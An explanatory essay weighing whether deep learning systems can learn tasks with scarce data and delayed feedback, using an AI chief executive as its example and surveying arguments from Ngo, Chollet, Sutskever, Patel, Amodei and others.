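# Can deep learning master tasks with little data and slow feedback?

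## The question and the example of the chief executive

Deep learning is a method of building software that learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Most well-known AI systems use it, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It has done best on tasks where examples are plentiful and every attempt gets quick feedback, such as recognising images, playing Go or writing code that a program can test. Chief executives and politicians, by contrast, make few large decisions, in circumstances that seldom recur, and may wait years to learn whether a decision was good. Researchers disagree about whether deep learning systems can learn to make such decisions well, and about what kind of training that would take.

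Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, used the job of chief executive to illustrate the difficulty in his 2020 report *AGI Safety from First Principles*. A chief executive sets the company's direction, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. Doing any of these well depends on the whole context of the firm and the world, including the firm's industry, size and culture, its standing with rivals and governments, and how all of that will change over decades. Training a system directly for this job would take an enormous number of trials, since training by trial and error often takes billions of steps even on much simpler tasks. Developers can run that many trials of a game because a computer can simulate the game exactly. Ngo thought it virtually impossible to simulate a company and its surroundings on that scale, and there are far too few real chief executives to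 provide the missing trials.

He used the example to separate two ways of building capable systems. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task. Ngo compared this to electricity, a general technology for which engineers still had to design every application. In the generalisation-based approach, a system handles new tasks with little or no specific training because it draws on what it learned elsewhere. He cited GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that learned to predict the next word and then did well on other language tasks without further training. Ngo expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot wherever developers can collect the data, including in self-driving cars and perhaps in most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. He expected the generalisation-based approach to produce a system that could run a company sooner, though he allowed that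 developers might train one directly for the job with a huge engineering effort.

Ngo admitted that the line between the two approaches is blurry. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned by playing against itself and then faced human opponents, who play differently, so self-play and play against humans could be counted as one task or two.

### How a network learns

The idea that a machine might run an organisation is older than deep learning. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes a 1958 remark by Friedberg, an early researcher in the field. Friedberg wrote that for a machine to practise a profession or direct an organisation, people must either turn the activity into an exact science or build a machine that can work without exact instructions. Nobody has turned management into an exact science, so the machine would have to learn how to do it.

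A neural network is a large mathematical function. Numbers go in, pass through layers of simple connected units, and come out as an answer. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights store what the network has learned. In training, an algorithm scores the network's output by some measure of success and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. A single shift achieves almost nothing, so the network becomes skilled only after an immense number of them. Every shift needs a signal of how good the output was, so training depends heavily on the number of examples and on how quickly the signal arrives.

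Language models get most of their signals from text. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the model reads a very large body of text and learns to give high probability to the next token (a word or piece of a word), given everything before it. Researchers call this next-token prediction. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to raise, which in slightly simplified notation is:

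J(θ) = E[ Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, xₜ for the actual token at position t, and P for the probability the model gave that token. The sum runs over every position in a text, and E is the average over all the texts. A position contributes about −0.7 if the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, and about −4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The correct token is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data, and one page yields hundreds of scored predictions at once. A lay account in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) puts the number of examples in the billions or trillions.

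When a model is trained to do an executive's job, this signal measures whether it predicted the words of the demonstrator (the person whose recorded behaviour the model learns to imitate), regardless of how the advice turned out. A memo that ruined a firm is therefore as good a training text as one that saved a firm.

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses a different signal: the model receives a reward or a penalty for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to reward. It needs a way to score attempts, but no demonstrator. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) sorts the training that follows pre-training by what it teaches. Fine-tuning on sample answers teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste using scores from a learned judge, and RL with verifiable rewards teaches judgement using a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check. Checkable tasks are those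 that a program can immediately mark right or wrong, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives mathematics and code generation as the usual cases. The same report attributes a growing share of recent progress to training after pre-training and to extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data.

RL can work with some delay in feedback, such as a reward that comes only at the end of a long series of actions. But the algorithm must then work out which earlier actions caused the result, a problem called credit assignment. If it loses a game after two hundred moves, it can't tell from the loss alone which move was responsible. The usual solution is to play many more games. Verma describes the classic RL setting as one in which an agent takes thousands of small steps in a simulator "you can reset for free", whereas a company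 can't be reset.

### Within and beyond the training distribution

A trained model is useful only if it generalises, meaning that it does well on cases it was not trained on. How hard that is depends on how the new cases relate to the training distribution, which is the range of cases the training examples came from and how often each kind occurred. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) gives a toy example in which a model learns to transform the string APPL by fixed rules. Testing it on APPL again stays within the distribution. PALP has the same letters in an unfamiliar order, while APPY is out of distribution because it contains a letter that was not in the training inputs. Many of a chief executive's problems look most like PALP. A price war, a nervous bank and a departing engineer are each familiar, but perhaps nobody has faced all three together.

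We may not find out what a model has learned from its examples until the distribution shifts. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), researchers trained models to follow two simple rules in which tokens play roles, and varied how strictly each token kept to one role during training. They then tested the models with the pairings reversed. Models with a small vocabulary of 100 tokens did well if training had let tokens play any role, but failed if it had tied each token to one role, apparently because they had learned which token usually goes where. Models with a larger vocabulary passed however strong the tie had been, because more varied data had pushed them towards the rule itself. The experiment is far simpler than running a company, but it shows that a model can score well on familiar cases without learning the underlying rule, and that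 variety in the data can help. Chollet similarly complains that AI researchers with unlimited training data can "buy" any level of skill at a task, and that the score then hides how well the system generalises.

The same distinction applies to whole tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) studies models that pick up a task from a few examples in their input. It separates new tasks that lie between those seen in training from genuinely novel ones, and tests the latter by training a model on only part of a family of tasks and trying it on the rest. Researchers call it transfer when training on one kind of task improves performance on another.

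It is hard to say where the training distribution of the largest language models ends. Because of this problem, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a small model trained on simple children's stories with essentially no spelling mistakes, so that a typo was certain to be new to it. Nothing in business is certain to be new to a large model in this way, because the internet holds executives' memoirs, court filings, case studies and many opinions about strategy. Reading about business decisions is well within the distribution, but making one inside a particular firm, with its private accounts and quarrels, may not be. Part of the dispute over the chief executive is about how much these two tasks differ.

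### Four difficulties in one job

"Lack of data" covers at least four problems, each of which occurs without the others in some settings. People who doubt that deep learning could run a company often speak of them as one problem.

Diagnosing a rare genetic disease is a task with few examples, since a clinic may see only a handful of patients in a decade. But a gene test can show within weeks whether a diagnosis is right, the relevant facts fit in a patient's file, and luck has little effect on the result.

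Feedback delay is the time between an action and the evidence of whether it was good. This delay is long for a manufacturer choosing a paint that will last ten years outdoors. The manufacturer can coat a thousand test panels in an afternoon, only a few facts about the recipe and the climate matter, and panels with the same coating age in much the same way. The only difficulty is waiting for the results, unless the manufacturer trusts a quicker test to predict how the paint will weather.

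Fixing a bug in a large program is hard because it requires broad context. The cause may be anywhere in a million lines of code, and a fix in one place can break something far away. But public repositories contain a vast number of past fixes, automated tests return results within minutes, and most programs give the same output each time for the same input.

Chance dominates a single game of backgammon. The board shows everything a player needs to know and the game is soon over, but a good player can still lose to bad dice. A computer can average out the luck by playing millions of games.

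So the effects of chance are easy to average out only when trials are plentiful. Suppose one policy for choosing acquisitions succeeds 55 per cent of the time and another succeeds 50 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, it takes roughly 1,600 acquisitions under each policy to tell them apart reliably. An executive who made ten acquisitions a year would need 160 years to test one policy.

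The chief executive faces all four difficulties, and they make each other worse. While a firm waits for the result of a strategy, the market changes, so the result becomes a poorer guide to the next decision. Breadth of context also makes past results less useful, since two decisions that share a name ("enter the Indian market") may have little else in common. Ngo's argument rests mainly on scarcity and breadth, while Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, put more weight on delay and chance. The remedy depends on which of these is the real obstacle. Transfer from tasks for which examples or trials are easy to get could make up for scarcity. Early indicators of success could shorten the delay, and a system that can take in more of a firm's records can account for more of the context, but none of these remedies would help much when the outcome is mostly luck.

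Ngo tends to group the difficulties together. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan asked him about general intelligence, and he mentioned coping with a wide range of environments, learning from few examples and acting coherently over long periods. He thought the three belong together because memorised rules of thumb stop working in all of them, and a system has to get "more out of less". That is plausible for running a company, but the paint manufacturer is a counterexample to the general claim. Its feedback takes a decade, yet a memorised table of recipes would work if there were enough old panels.

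### Long horizons in training, in skill and in motive

"Long-term" also has several meanings. The planning horizon of a decision is how far ahead the decision-maker must consider its consequences. This horizon can be long even when the feedback delay is short. A chess program, for example, may have to look many moves ahead but still receive the result within minutes.

The horizon of a training objective also does not determine the horizon of the skill that training produces. Next-token prediction scores each prediction after one token. When a model learns from records of grandmasters' chess games, however, the next token may be a sacrifice that prepares an attack ten moves later, and a model that could work out the attack would predict the move better than one that could not. An immediate signal can therefore favour a skill with a long planning horizon. It does not guarantee one, since a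 model might score well enough by learning which moves are common in similar positions. Conversely, an agent rewarded only at the end of a long game may learn quick reactions that happen to win, without ever looking ahead.

Ngo told Filan that he expected AI systems to beat people at a wide range of tasks lasting five minutes, an hour or possibly a day before they could do work that takes six months or a year, such as starting a company. He guessed that each tenfold increase in task length would be about as hard as the one before.

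The ability to plan far ahead is also different from the desire to bring about a distant result. Ngo's report defines intelligence as understanding how to do a task and treats the motivation to do it separately. A system might draw up an excellent thirty-year plan for a railway because a user asked for one, yet have no goal of its own that outlasts the conversation. The puzzle of the chief executive is about the ability to plan. Whether AI systems would come to pursue long-term goals of their own is an important question in AI safety, but a model's skill at planning does not settle it.

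There are four main positions on that puzzle. One, which draws on criticism like Chollet's, is that a network's skill stays close to its training data, so success with text and code is weak evidence of success in a boardroom. Ngo expects general skills to carry over from data-rich tasks, much as people use abilities at the office that evolution and childhood gave them for other purposes. Others would train systems directly on long tasks and accept the extra time and computing that delayed feedback requires. Barak and Edelman doubt that there is much to master, since beyond some horizon the world is too chaotic for a cleverer strategist to gain much advantage.

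## The case that skill stays close to the training data

Sceptics about using deep learning for executive decisions usually start from the claim that neural networks are competent only where their training data is dense. Developers can provide dense data for code and mathematics, but not for a chief executive's decisions.

The claim is older than chatbots. In Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called deep learning a tool for perceptual classification, such as recognising syllables and objects. He argued that a system with explicit rules can apply a universal rule to any new case, whereas a network needs many examples to approximate one. Language models have since done much more than classify, but the need for many examples is also central to the work of François Chollet, the engineer who created the deep learning library Keras.

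### Networks as fitted curves

Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, describes deep learning models as "big, parametric curves fitted to large datasets". Suppose a café owner plots ice-cream sales against temperature for days between 10 and 30 degrees and draws a curve through the points. The curve will give a good estimate for 22.5 degrees even if no day was exactly that warm, because the records include days slightly cooler and slightly warmer. It may be badly wrong at 42 degrees, where there are no records to limit its shape. A neural network has billions of adjustable numbers instead of a few, and it takes in images or text instead of temperatures, but Chollet thinks it is also unreliable far from its training data.

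He calls what networks can do "local generalisation". A network can recognise dogs in new photographs if its training set included enough variety in lighting and camera angle. But in his example, a network trained without images of sofas will label a leopard-print sofa as a leopard.

The weights also stay fixed once training ends, so Chollet compares a trained model to a database that nobody updates. On his account, learning to predict the next token across the web gives a language model millions of small text-processing programs, and a prompt fetches some of them. If a user asks for an explanation of list sorting in the voice of a pirate, the model fetches the explanation and then the style. A problem's difficulty for the model would then depend on how unfamiliar it is, and hardly at all on how complex it is. For some months after its release, ChatGPT would answer that ten kilos of steel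 weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the internet is full of the trick question in which the weights are equal. Developers fixed that error, but Chollet complains that they correct such errors one at a time without addressing the cause.

The pirate example also shows a difficulty for Chollet's account. He argues that models can blend what they have stored but can't recombine it into new programs, and it is hard to say where blending ends and recombination begins.

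His moon landing example is the closest to the chief executive's problem. A network that learned by trial and error to land a rocket on the moon would need tens of thousands of launches, or even millions, with different settings. Human engineers can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts. An executive can't make millions of attempts either, and so needs the engineers' ability to model an unfamiliar situation from a few observations. However, the example assumes a network trained only on launches. A language model trained on physics textbooks might calculate the trajectory much as the engineers would, so the example is weaker evidence against models with broad pre-training.

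### Skill and the efficiency of learning

Chollet uses an extreme case to argue that developers can "buy" skill. With nearly unlimited recordings of a video game, a program could find the recorded situation most like the current one and copy the move that worked. It would play better than any human but fail if the rules changed slightly.

For this reason Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. His definition applies to a stated range of tasks, and it allows for the system's prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the tasks. Roughly:

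intelligence ≈ range of new situations handled well ÷ (prior knowledge + relevant experience)

Two managers who each rescue a failing retailer have shown the same skill, but if one had worked in the trade for two years and the other for thirty, the first is more intelligent by this measure. A network that did the same after reading every business book in print would rank below both.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. A company's shareholders could ignore that dispute, because they want skill and needn't care how wastefully a system acquired it. Efficiency still matters for an AI chief executive because nobody can get large amounts of experience of running companies to train it on.

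Chollet has changed his mind about part of this. He long held that making models larger did nothing for their ability to adapt, but he now accepts that a system can adapt if it searches for solutions, or adjusts its own weights, while it works on a problem. His evidence came from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles he designed, each with its own rule. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model solved most of them, and Chollet saw signs of genuine fluid intelligence. But he objected that the best score had cost more than $20,000 a puzzle, which looked to him like brute force. That objection is now much weaker, since Google's later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent at $0.52 a puzzle, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

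The strongest systems are therefore no longer well described as frozen curves. Chollet's point about experience holds up better, because the price of solving a puzzle doesn't include the practice a system had before the test.

### The student with 10,000 hours of practice

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks this practice explains a lot. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that a model could pass very hard tests and still fail at simple bug fixes. When asked to fix a bug in a program, it might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

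Sutskever suggested that developers are partly responsible. AI companies have teams that build RL environments, which are scored practice tasks, and these teams take ideas from the tests they want a new model to do well on. He compared the model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expected the second student to have the better career, and thought that models are like the first student to an even greater degree.

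Sutskever accepts that people may learn sight and movement from little data because evolution has already taught them so much. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so he infers that people have a better method of learning. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing storage capacities. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while the connections in a brain could hold something like 100 terabytes. Genes can specify the brain's layout, instincts and way of learning, but they can't hold most of what an adult knows. People must learn that within a lifetime, from much less data than the largest models receive.

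Sutskever expects researchers to find a better way of training models, and he takes human beings as proof that one exists. He doesn't conclude that deep learning is the wrong tool, because his claim is only about the models of 2025, whereas Chollet's is about curve fitting in general.

### Learning on the job

Most people become good at a job by doing it. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, centred a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast on this point. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools from language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these short, text-only tasks, but it bothered him more that they didn't improve. A model would pick up his preferences during a session and lose them when it ended. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about the audience and his taste, without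 anyone designing a training course for each part of their work.

Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and handing the next pupil written notes on what went wrong. No pupil would learn to play, however good the notes became. David Hugh-Jones gives a reason in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025). He borrows the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which people reveal in practice but can't fully write down. He thinks negotiation and management involve a lot of it. A new chief executive has to find out which director will quietly block a plan and whose sales forecasts are always too optimistic. These facts aren't on the internet, and the executive learns them a few at a time, often after something has gone wrong.

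Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied beneath Patel's essay that the difference between how people and models learn is one of degree. He suggested that people learn on the job mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like RL. He said models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but were improving at both. He also expected developers to make up for slow learning with a large volume of training, since once a model learns a skill, every copy of it can use that skill.

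*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes an industry that builds RL environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this advance training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that if they won't, artificial general intelligence isn't close. Greenblatt's remark about copies suggests a third possibility, in which advance training is clumsy but still worthwhile because millions of copies share it. That works well for Excel, which is the same in every office, but less well for the politics of one company's board.

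Ege Erdil, formerly of the research institute Epoch AI, also thinks that real jobs contain messy detail that short descriptions of them leave out. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, and a 30 per cent chance that it would happen within ten. Only part of that estimate is about learning, and much of it rests on the cost of computing and on his expectation that the industry's revenue growth would slow, as it usually does in young industries. Growth hasn't slowed much so far at Nvidia, the chip maker whose sales he used as his measure. Fortune reported that its quarterly revenue had doubled within a year (*Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, August 2026). Erdil doesn't doubt that AI can do all remote work, since he co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to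 automate all work (Dwarkesh Podcast, *AGI is still 30 years away*).

Erdil argues that AI will master a task sooner if evolution did little to prepare people for it and if a model can train on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. Running a large organisation meets the first condition, because it is a recent skill and people are bad at it, but he expects the shortage of data to be "particularly severe". He predicted that AI would make senior managers much more productive but would not replace them, partly for social and legal reasons.

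### What human experts need

A shortage of feedback limits people too. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from rival schools, one that studied the errors of expert intuition and one that studied its successes, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed about when to trust it. The environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the expert must have had the chance to learn its regularities through practice and feedback. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that these conditions are connected, because experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

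Chess meets both conditions, and masters learn to recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Experienced fire commanders also do well. Klein's team found that they usually think of a single plan, run through it in their heads and act on it if it seems to work. Clinical psychologists did badly at forecasting outcomes such as violence or academic success. In about 20 studies that Paul Meehl reviewed in 1954, simple statistical formulas beat the human judges almost every time.

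In *Strategic decisions*, McKinsey Quarterly asked Klein and Kahneman about entering markets, buying companies and investing in research. Klein said none of these is really a predictable environment, but he thought they had enough structure to make an executive's intuition worth hearing. Kahneman was more suspicious. He thought companies tend to promote people who took foolish risks and got lucky, and that hindsight then convinces everyone that those people were wise.

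This only partly supports the sceptical view. It suggests that a network trained on a few late results, heavily affected by luck, would not become a great strategist, but not that it would do worse than a person learning from the same results. If people's strategic judgement is weak, a machine doesn't have to be very good to match it. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. Goldberg built a formula to imitate each clinician, and the formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated because they were consistent from case to case. A model that imitated executives might improve on them in the same way, though it would also copy any bad habits that had succeeded by luck.

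Suppose instead that good executives do have strategic skill. They carry out too few grand strategies to have learned much of it from the results. They probably learned it from thousands of meetings, budgets and negotiations, where feedback comes sooner. If so, people already transfer skills from tasks with plenty of data to tasks with little, and the sceptic has to argue that networks are much worse at this than people. Kahneman and Klein can't settle that, so the sceptic has to rely on Sutskever's comparison.

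### Has the model seen it before?

Language models routinely do things that nobody trained them to do, such as drafting a rhyming tenancy agreement for a lighthouse. Chollet argues that the training text covers more than it seems to. Although the whole request is new, leases, lighthouses and rhyme each appear many times in the text. He suspects that the world is similar, with nearly everything we encounter being a new arrangement of a fairly small number of recurring elements, so that true novelty is rarer than it looks. He calls this the kaleidoscope hypothesis. Sutskever similarly described pre-training data as the world "as projected by people onto text". He said that when a model makes a mistake, it may be because the data happened to give that point less support, though he admitted that "support" was a loose term.

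If we treat every success as proof that the data covered the task and every failure as proof that it didn't, no result could count against the theory that skill stays close to the training data. The theory's defenders need a way to measure coverage that doesn't depend on the model's performance, such as how often the relevant material appears in the training data.

The answer also weakens the sceptic's case about the chief executive, since the same text covers much of management. To keep the conclusion, a sceptic must show that the text lacks the knowledge that matters. Chollet's theory doesn't establish this alone, so Patel's argument about private and tacit knowledge is important to the case.

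### What would count against the view

If skill stays close to the data, ability should be uneven, with a model doing very well at tasks that are public and easy to mark but poorly at closely related ones. Hugh-Jones expects "a slow grind where different domains of expertise are conquered one by one". He wonders whether even a town planner's skills in Leeds would be much use in Bristol. Running a company would come late in that sequence, and a system that had learned to run a supermarket chain might have to start almost from scratch with a shipping line.

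Uneven ability is weak evidence by itself, because a model with general but immature skills would also be better at some jobs than at others. The source of improvements is more informative. The sceptics' case is stronger if models get better at negotiating only after developers add negotiations to the training, and weaker if training on code alone has the same effect. It would be strong evidence against Chollet's version if a model learned unfamiliar tasks from as few examples as people need, using material that its developers could show was absent from the training data.

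Patel's version could be tested without waiting a decade for a strategy to play out. A company could give a model and a new human employee the same records and the same comments from colleagues, then compare them after six months. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as quickly and easily as a person by 2032. That December he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that companies would probably release something they called continual learning within a year, but that matching people at it might take another five to ten years.

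## The case that general skills carry over to tasks with little data

No human chief executive gets thousands of attempts at the job either, and some still do it well. Ngo's case for the generalisation-based approach starts from this fact. Laid out in steps, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Evolution and childhood trained people on tasks very unlike running a company.
2. Some people nevertheless become good chief executives with little further training.
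3. They must be reusing broad skills that they learned on other tasks, such as abstraction, planning and learning from others.
4. Neural networks can learn equally broad skills from data-rich tasks.
5. So a network could run a company well with little or no training in running companies.

Ngo emphasized abstraction because it lets people see what different situations have in common instead of learning about each one separately. Language and an understanding of other minds let them share what they learn. He suggested giving machines such skills by training an RL agent to follow instructions in a simulated world. Even if that world were very different from ours, the agent might learn how to plan and how to learn, and then adapt quickly to real tasks.

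### What evolution and childhood taught

Some of an executive's work resembles what our ancestors did. They formed alliances, shared out scarce food and judged who would keep a promise, and children do much the same in a playground. An executive who wins over a hostile director is using skills that evolution probably favoured. Finance and pricing are better examples for Ngo's argument, since nothing in the ancestral environment resembled them.

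Evolution also favoured people who left more descendants, a result that takes decades to arrive and depends on a lifetime of choices. Text prediction provides no such feedback. On this view, evolution was a vast training run, and its slow feedback may be why people can stick to a plan for years. If such feedback is essential, developers would have to supply something like it at great expense. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, included this possibility in her estimates of training costs.

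Defenders of Ngo's argument can reply with Erdil's point that genes can't hold most of what an adult knows. In his interview *Andrej Karpathy* (October 2025), Patel suggested that evolution gives people an algorithm for finding knowledge. That supports Ngo in one way, because people aren't born knowing how to set corporate strategy. But today's networks may lack that algorithm.

Speaking to Patel in 2025, Sutskever suggested that emotions might be one thing evolution supplied. He had read about a person who stopped feeling them after brain damage. This person remained articulate and could solve little puzzles, but took hours to choose a pair of socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever compared emotions to a value function, which in RL estimates how well things are going before the final result arrives. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, doesn't have to finish the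 game to know that something went wrong. Executives need a similar sense, since their results may be years away. Sutskever thought a model might acquire such a sense from pre-training, but he wasn't certain.

### How much practice executives have had

The claim that executives need little further training is misleading, because a chief executive who has worked 2,000 hours a year for 30 years has had 60,000 hours of practice, and may have spent many of them running a team, then a department, then a division. Founders are better evidence for Ngo's view that general skills carry over. Mark Zuckerberg was 19 when he started Facebook, so he can't have learned the job by rising through management. However, many other young founders failed.

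Even the 60,000 hours are not much by the standards of RL. If every minute at work counted as a separate trial, they would contain 3.6 million trials, far fewer than the billions of steps that training often takes on simpler tasks. Either people bring a lot with them to their first job or they learn a lot from each experience. Both possibilities support Ngo's claim about people, but if Sutskever is right that networks learn less from each experience, only the first gives much support to Ngo's claim about networks.

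Selection is a more serious problem. Boards choose chief executives from a large pool of managers, so the success of good executives shows only that general human abilities are enough for a few people. Ngo could answer that developers need only one good system because they can copy it, but they would first have to recognise it. If a board can't tell skill from luck in an executive's ten acquisitions, it would have the same trouble judging ten candidate models.

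### From brains to networks

The example of humans shows at most that broad skills can be enough to master tasks with little data. Gradient descent, the usual algorithm for adjusting a network's weights, may still not produce those skills from text.

Ngo told Filan that neural networks and brains have a lot in common, despite many differences, and that within decades networks could use as much computing as a human brain, or even as all the brains in human history. By then, he argued, anyone who gives networks little chance of matching human generality needs a specific reason. In his 2020 report, he considered one possible reason, that general intelligence arose only because early humans were in a social "arms race" with each other, and replied that developers could recreate such a contest between artificial agents.

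Sutskever's claim that models generalise much worse than people is the kind of specific reason Ngo asked for, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the comparison behind it is misleading. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), he agreed that models need trillions of words and people don't, but pointed out that a network starts from random weights while a baby's brain already has a lot of structure. He placed pre-training somewhere between evolution and human learning, which would make a single lifetime the wrong comparison. His argument is stronger for sight and movement than for mathematics and programming, which were Sutskever's examples.

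Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, is wary of the analogy. He told Patel that a zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution has built the skill in, whereas developers train models to imitate documents from the internet. He called pre-training "crappy evolution", a practical way to give models a starting point for other kinds of learning.

Ngo moved away from the analogy. He had started a doctorate on the links between human and artificial intelligence, but he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in 2022 that he could gain more confidence by studying the most advanced systems directly.

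### What a language model brings to the job

A language model's pre-training text already covers much of management, and a user can put the details of a particular firm into the prompt. If the model can combine the two, it may have little left to learn from training on the task itself.

Ngo told Wiblin that a system with hardly any training as a chief executive might do the job well by using a sophisticated model of the world to work out which actions lead to which outcomes. A ferry company considering a fare increase may have no record of a similar one. But if the system knows that the island has no bridge, that the rival's boats are full and that the regulator reviews fares in spring, it can predict much of the increase's likely effect without trying it first. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) similarly calls planning "an efficient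 way to leverage limited data".

With plentiful data, a system may even learn rules of thumb instead of learning to plan. Ngo wasn't sure that the systems that play the complicated video games StarCraft and Dota plan at all. They have had so much practice that they may rely on rules such as going left when an enemy approaches the base. Such rules would be useless in a new business, so the training has to be broad enough that memorising them doesn't work.

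Amodei thinks that broad training data made language models' skills carry over to new text. He told Patel that OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of literary writing, and getting better at that didn't help it much with other text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and began to generalise. Amodei recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices that it had never seen, and it continued the pattern, though not very well. He expects the same to happen with RL as developers extend training from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

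Amodei gives the same answer to Patel's objection to practice environments for skills such as using Excel. He says Anthropic builds them to get a broad mixture from which general skill emerges, much as developers don't choose pre-training text to teach a model one particular document. Anthropic has published too little about its training for outsiders to check whether the mixture produces general skill.

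Ngo and colleagues give some smaller examples. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it then followed them in French. Some models trained on short algorithmic problems can solve longer ones of the same kind. Both are real but limited cases of transfer. InstructGPT's pre-training data probably included plenty of French, and a longer problem of the same kind still follows the same rules, while a company that enters a new market may face different ones.

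### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up facts or a new task from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Amodei's house prices are an example. As the model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to predict later tokens. Researchers only partly understand what it computes with them. Karpathy recalled research in which a network received points on a line and learned to predict further points, apparently by steps resembling gradient descent. He thought models might run a small learning process like this internally as they read.

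Models store the contents of a prompt in far more detail than the contents of their training data. Patel calculated that a version of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training text, but about 320 kilobytes for each token in the prompt, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the prompt to working memory. A model asked about a book will often be roughly right, but it does much better when the chapter is in the prompt.

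For an AI chief executive, the equivalent of the chapter would be the firm's accounts, contracts and board minutes. Amodei said that a million tokens is a lot, and that reading a million words would take him days or weeks. If a model can learn from a company's records what a new employee takes months to learn, a shortage of training data about that company hardly matters.

But the length of a prompt is limited. At Patel's rate, a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes of storage, more than twice the size of the model's weights. Patel pointed out that prompts grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had grown little since, and that people found that models used very long ones less well. Amodei replied that these are engineering problems, and that a model may do badly at long prompts because its developers trained it on short ones.

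Even a million tokens is small compared to a company's records. If 1,000 employees each write twenty 100-word emails a day, they produce two million words daily, so somebody has to decide what the model should read. The model could search the records itself, but knowing which complaint from a junior accountant deserves attention is already a large part of an executive's skill.

What a model learns in context is also lost when the conversation ends, so *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares current systems to people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new lasting memories. Developers can save notes for the next session, but Patel's saxophone example shows why notes may not be enough.

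Amodei's best counterexample is programming. He told Patel that a new engineer might need six months to understand a company's code, while a model can just read it. He added that users of Anthropic's coding tool rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code itself records past work. I think Patel is right that few other jobs leave such a complete record.

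An AI executive could get some of the missing information by asking questions, as Amodei expects an AI video editor to do with Patel's staff. But a director who intends to block a plan is unlikely to say so when asked.

A complete record of the firm could give the model every fact about its customers and debts, but it would contain only a few large strategic decisions, each with a result that depended partly on luck. Long prompts can therefore supply missing facts about the firm, but the model has to get good strategic judgement from another source.

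Ku, Griffiths and Chan, of Google DeepMind and Princeton, compare how models learn with how animals adapt. Genetic evolution suits features of an environment that stay the same over generations, while learning within a lifetime suits features that change, provided reliable cues are available. They hypothesise that similar conditions determine whether a model relies on its weights or on its prompt. Business changes quickly enough to favour learning from the prompt, but its cues are often unreliable, as when sales rise because a rival's factory has burned down.

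Where cues are good, the best models can now learn a lot from very few trials. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a test of this in his newsletter. An agent receives a sample of an unknown material, a simulator of how heat moves through it and the result of one heating experiment. It can design four more experiments, and must then report the material's thermal properties and predict a measurement that it isn't allowed to make. The simulator may be wrong in ways the agent isn't told about, for example because the sample contains a glued joint. When the simulator lacked some of the real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings.

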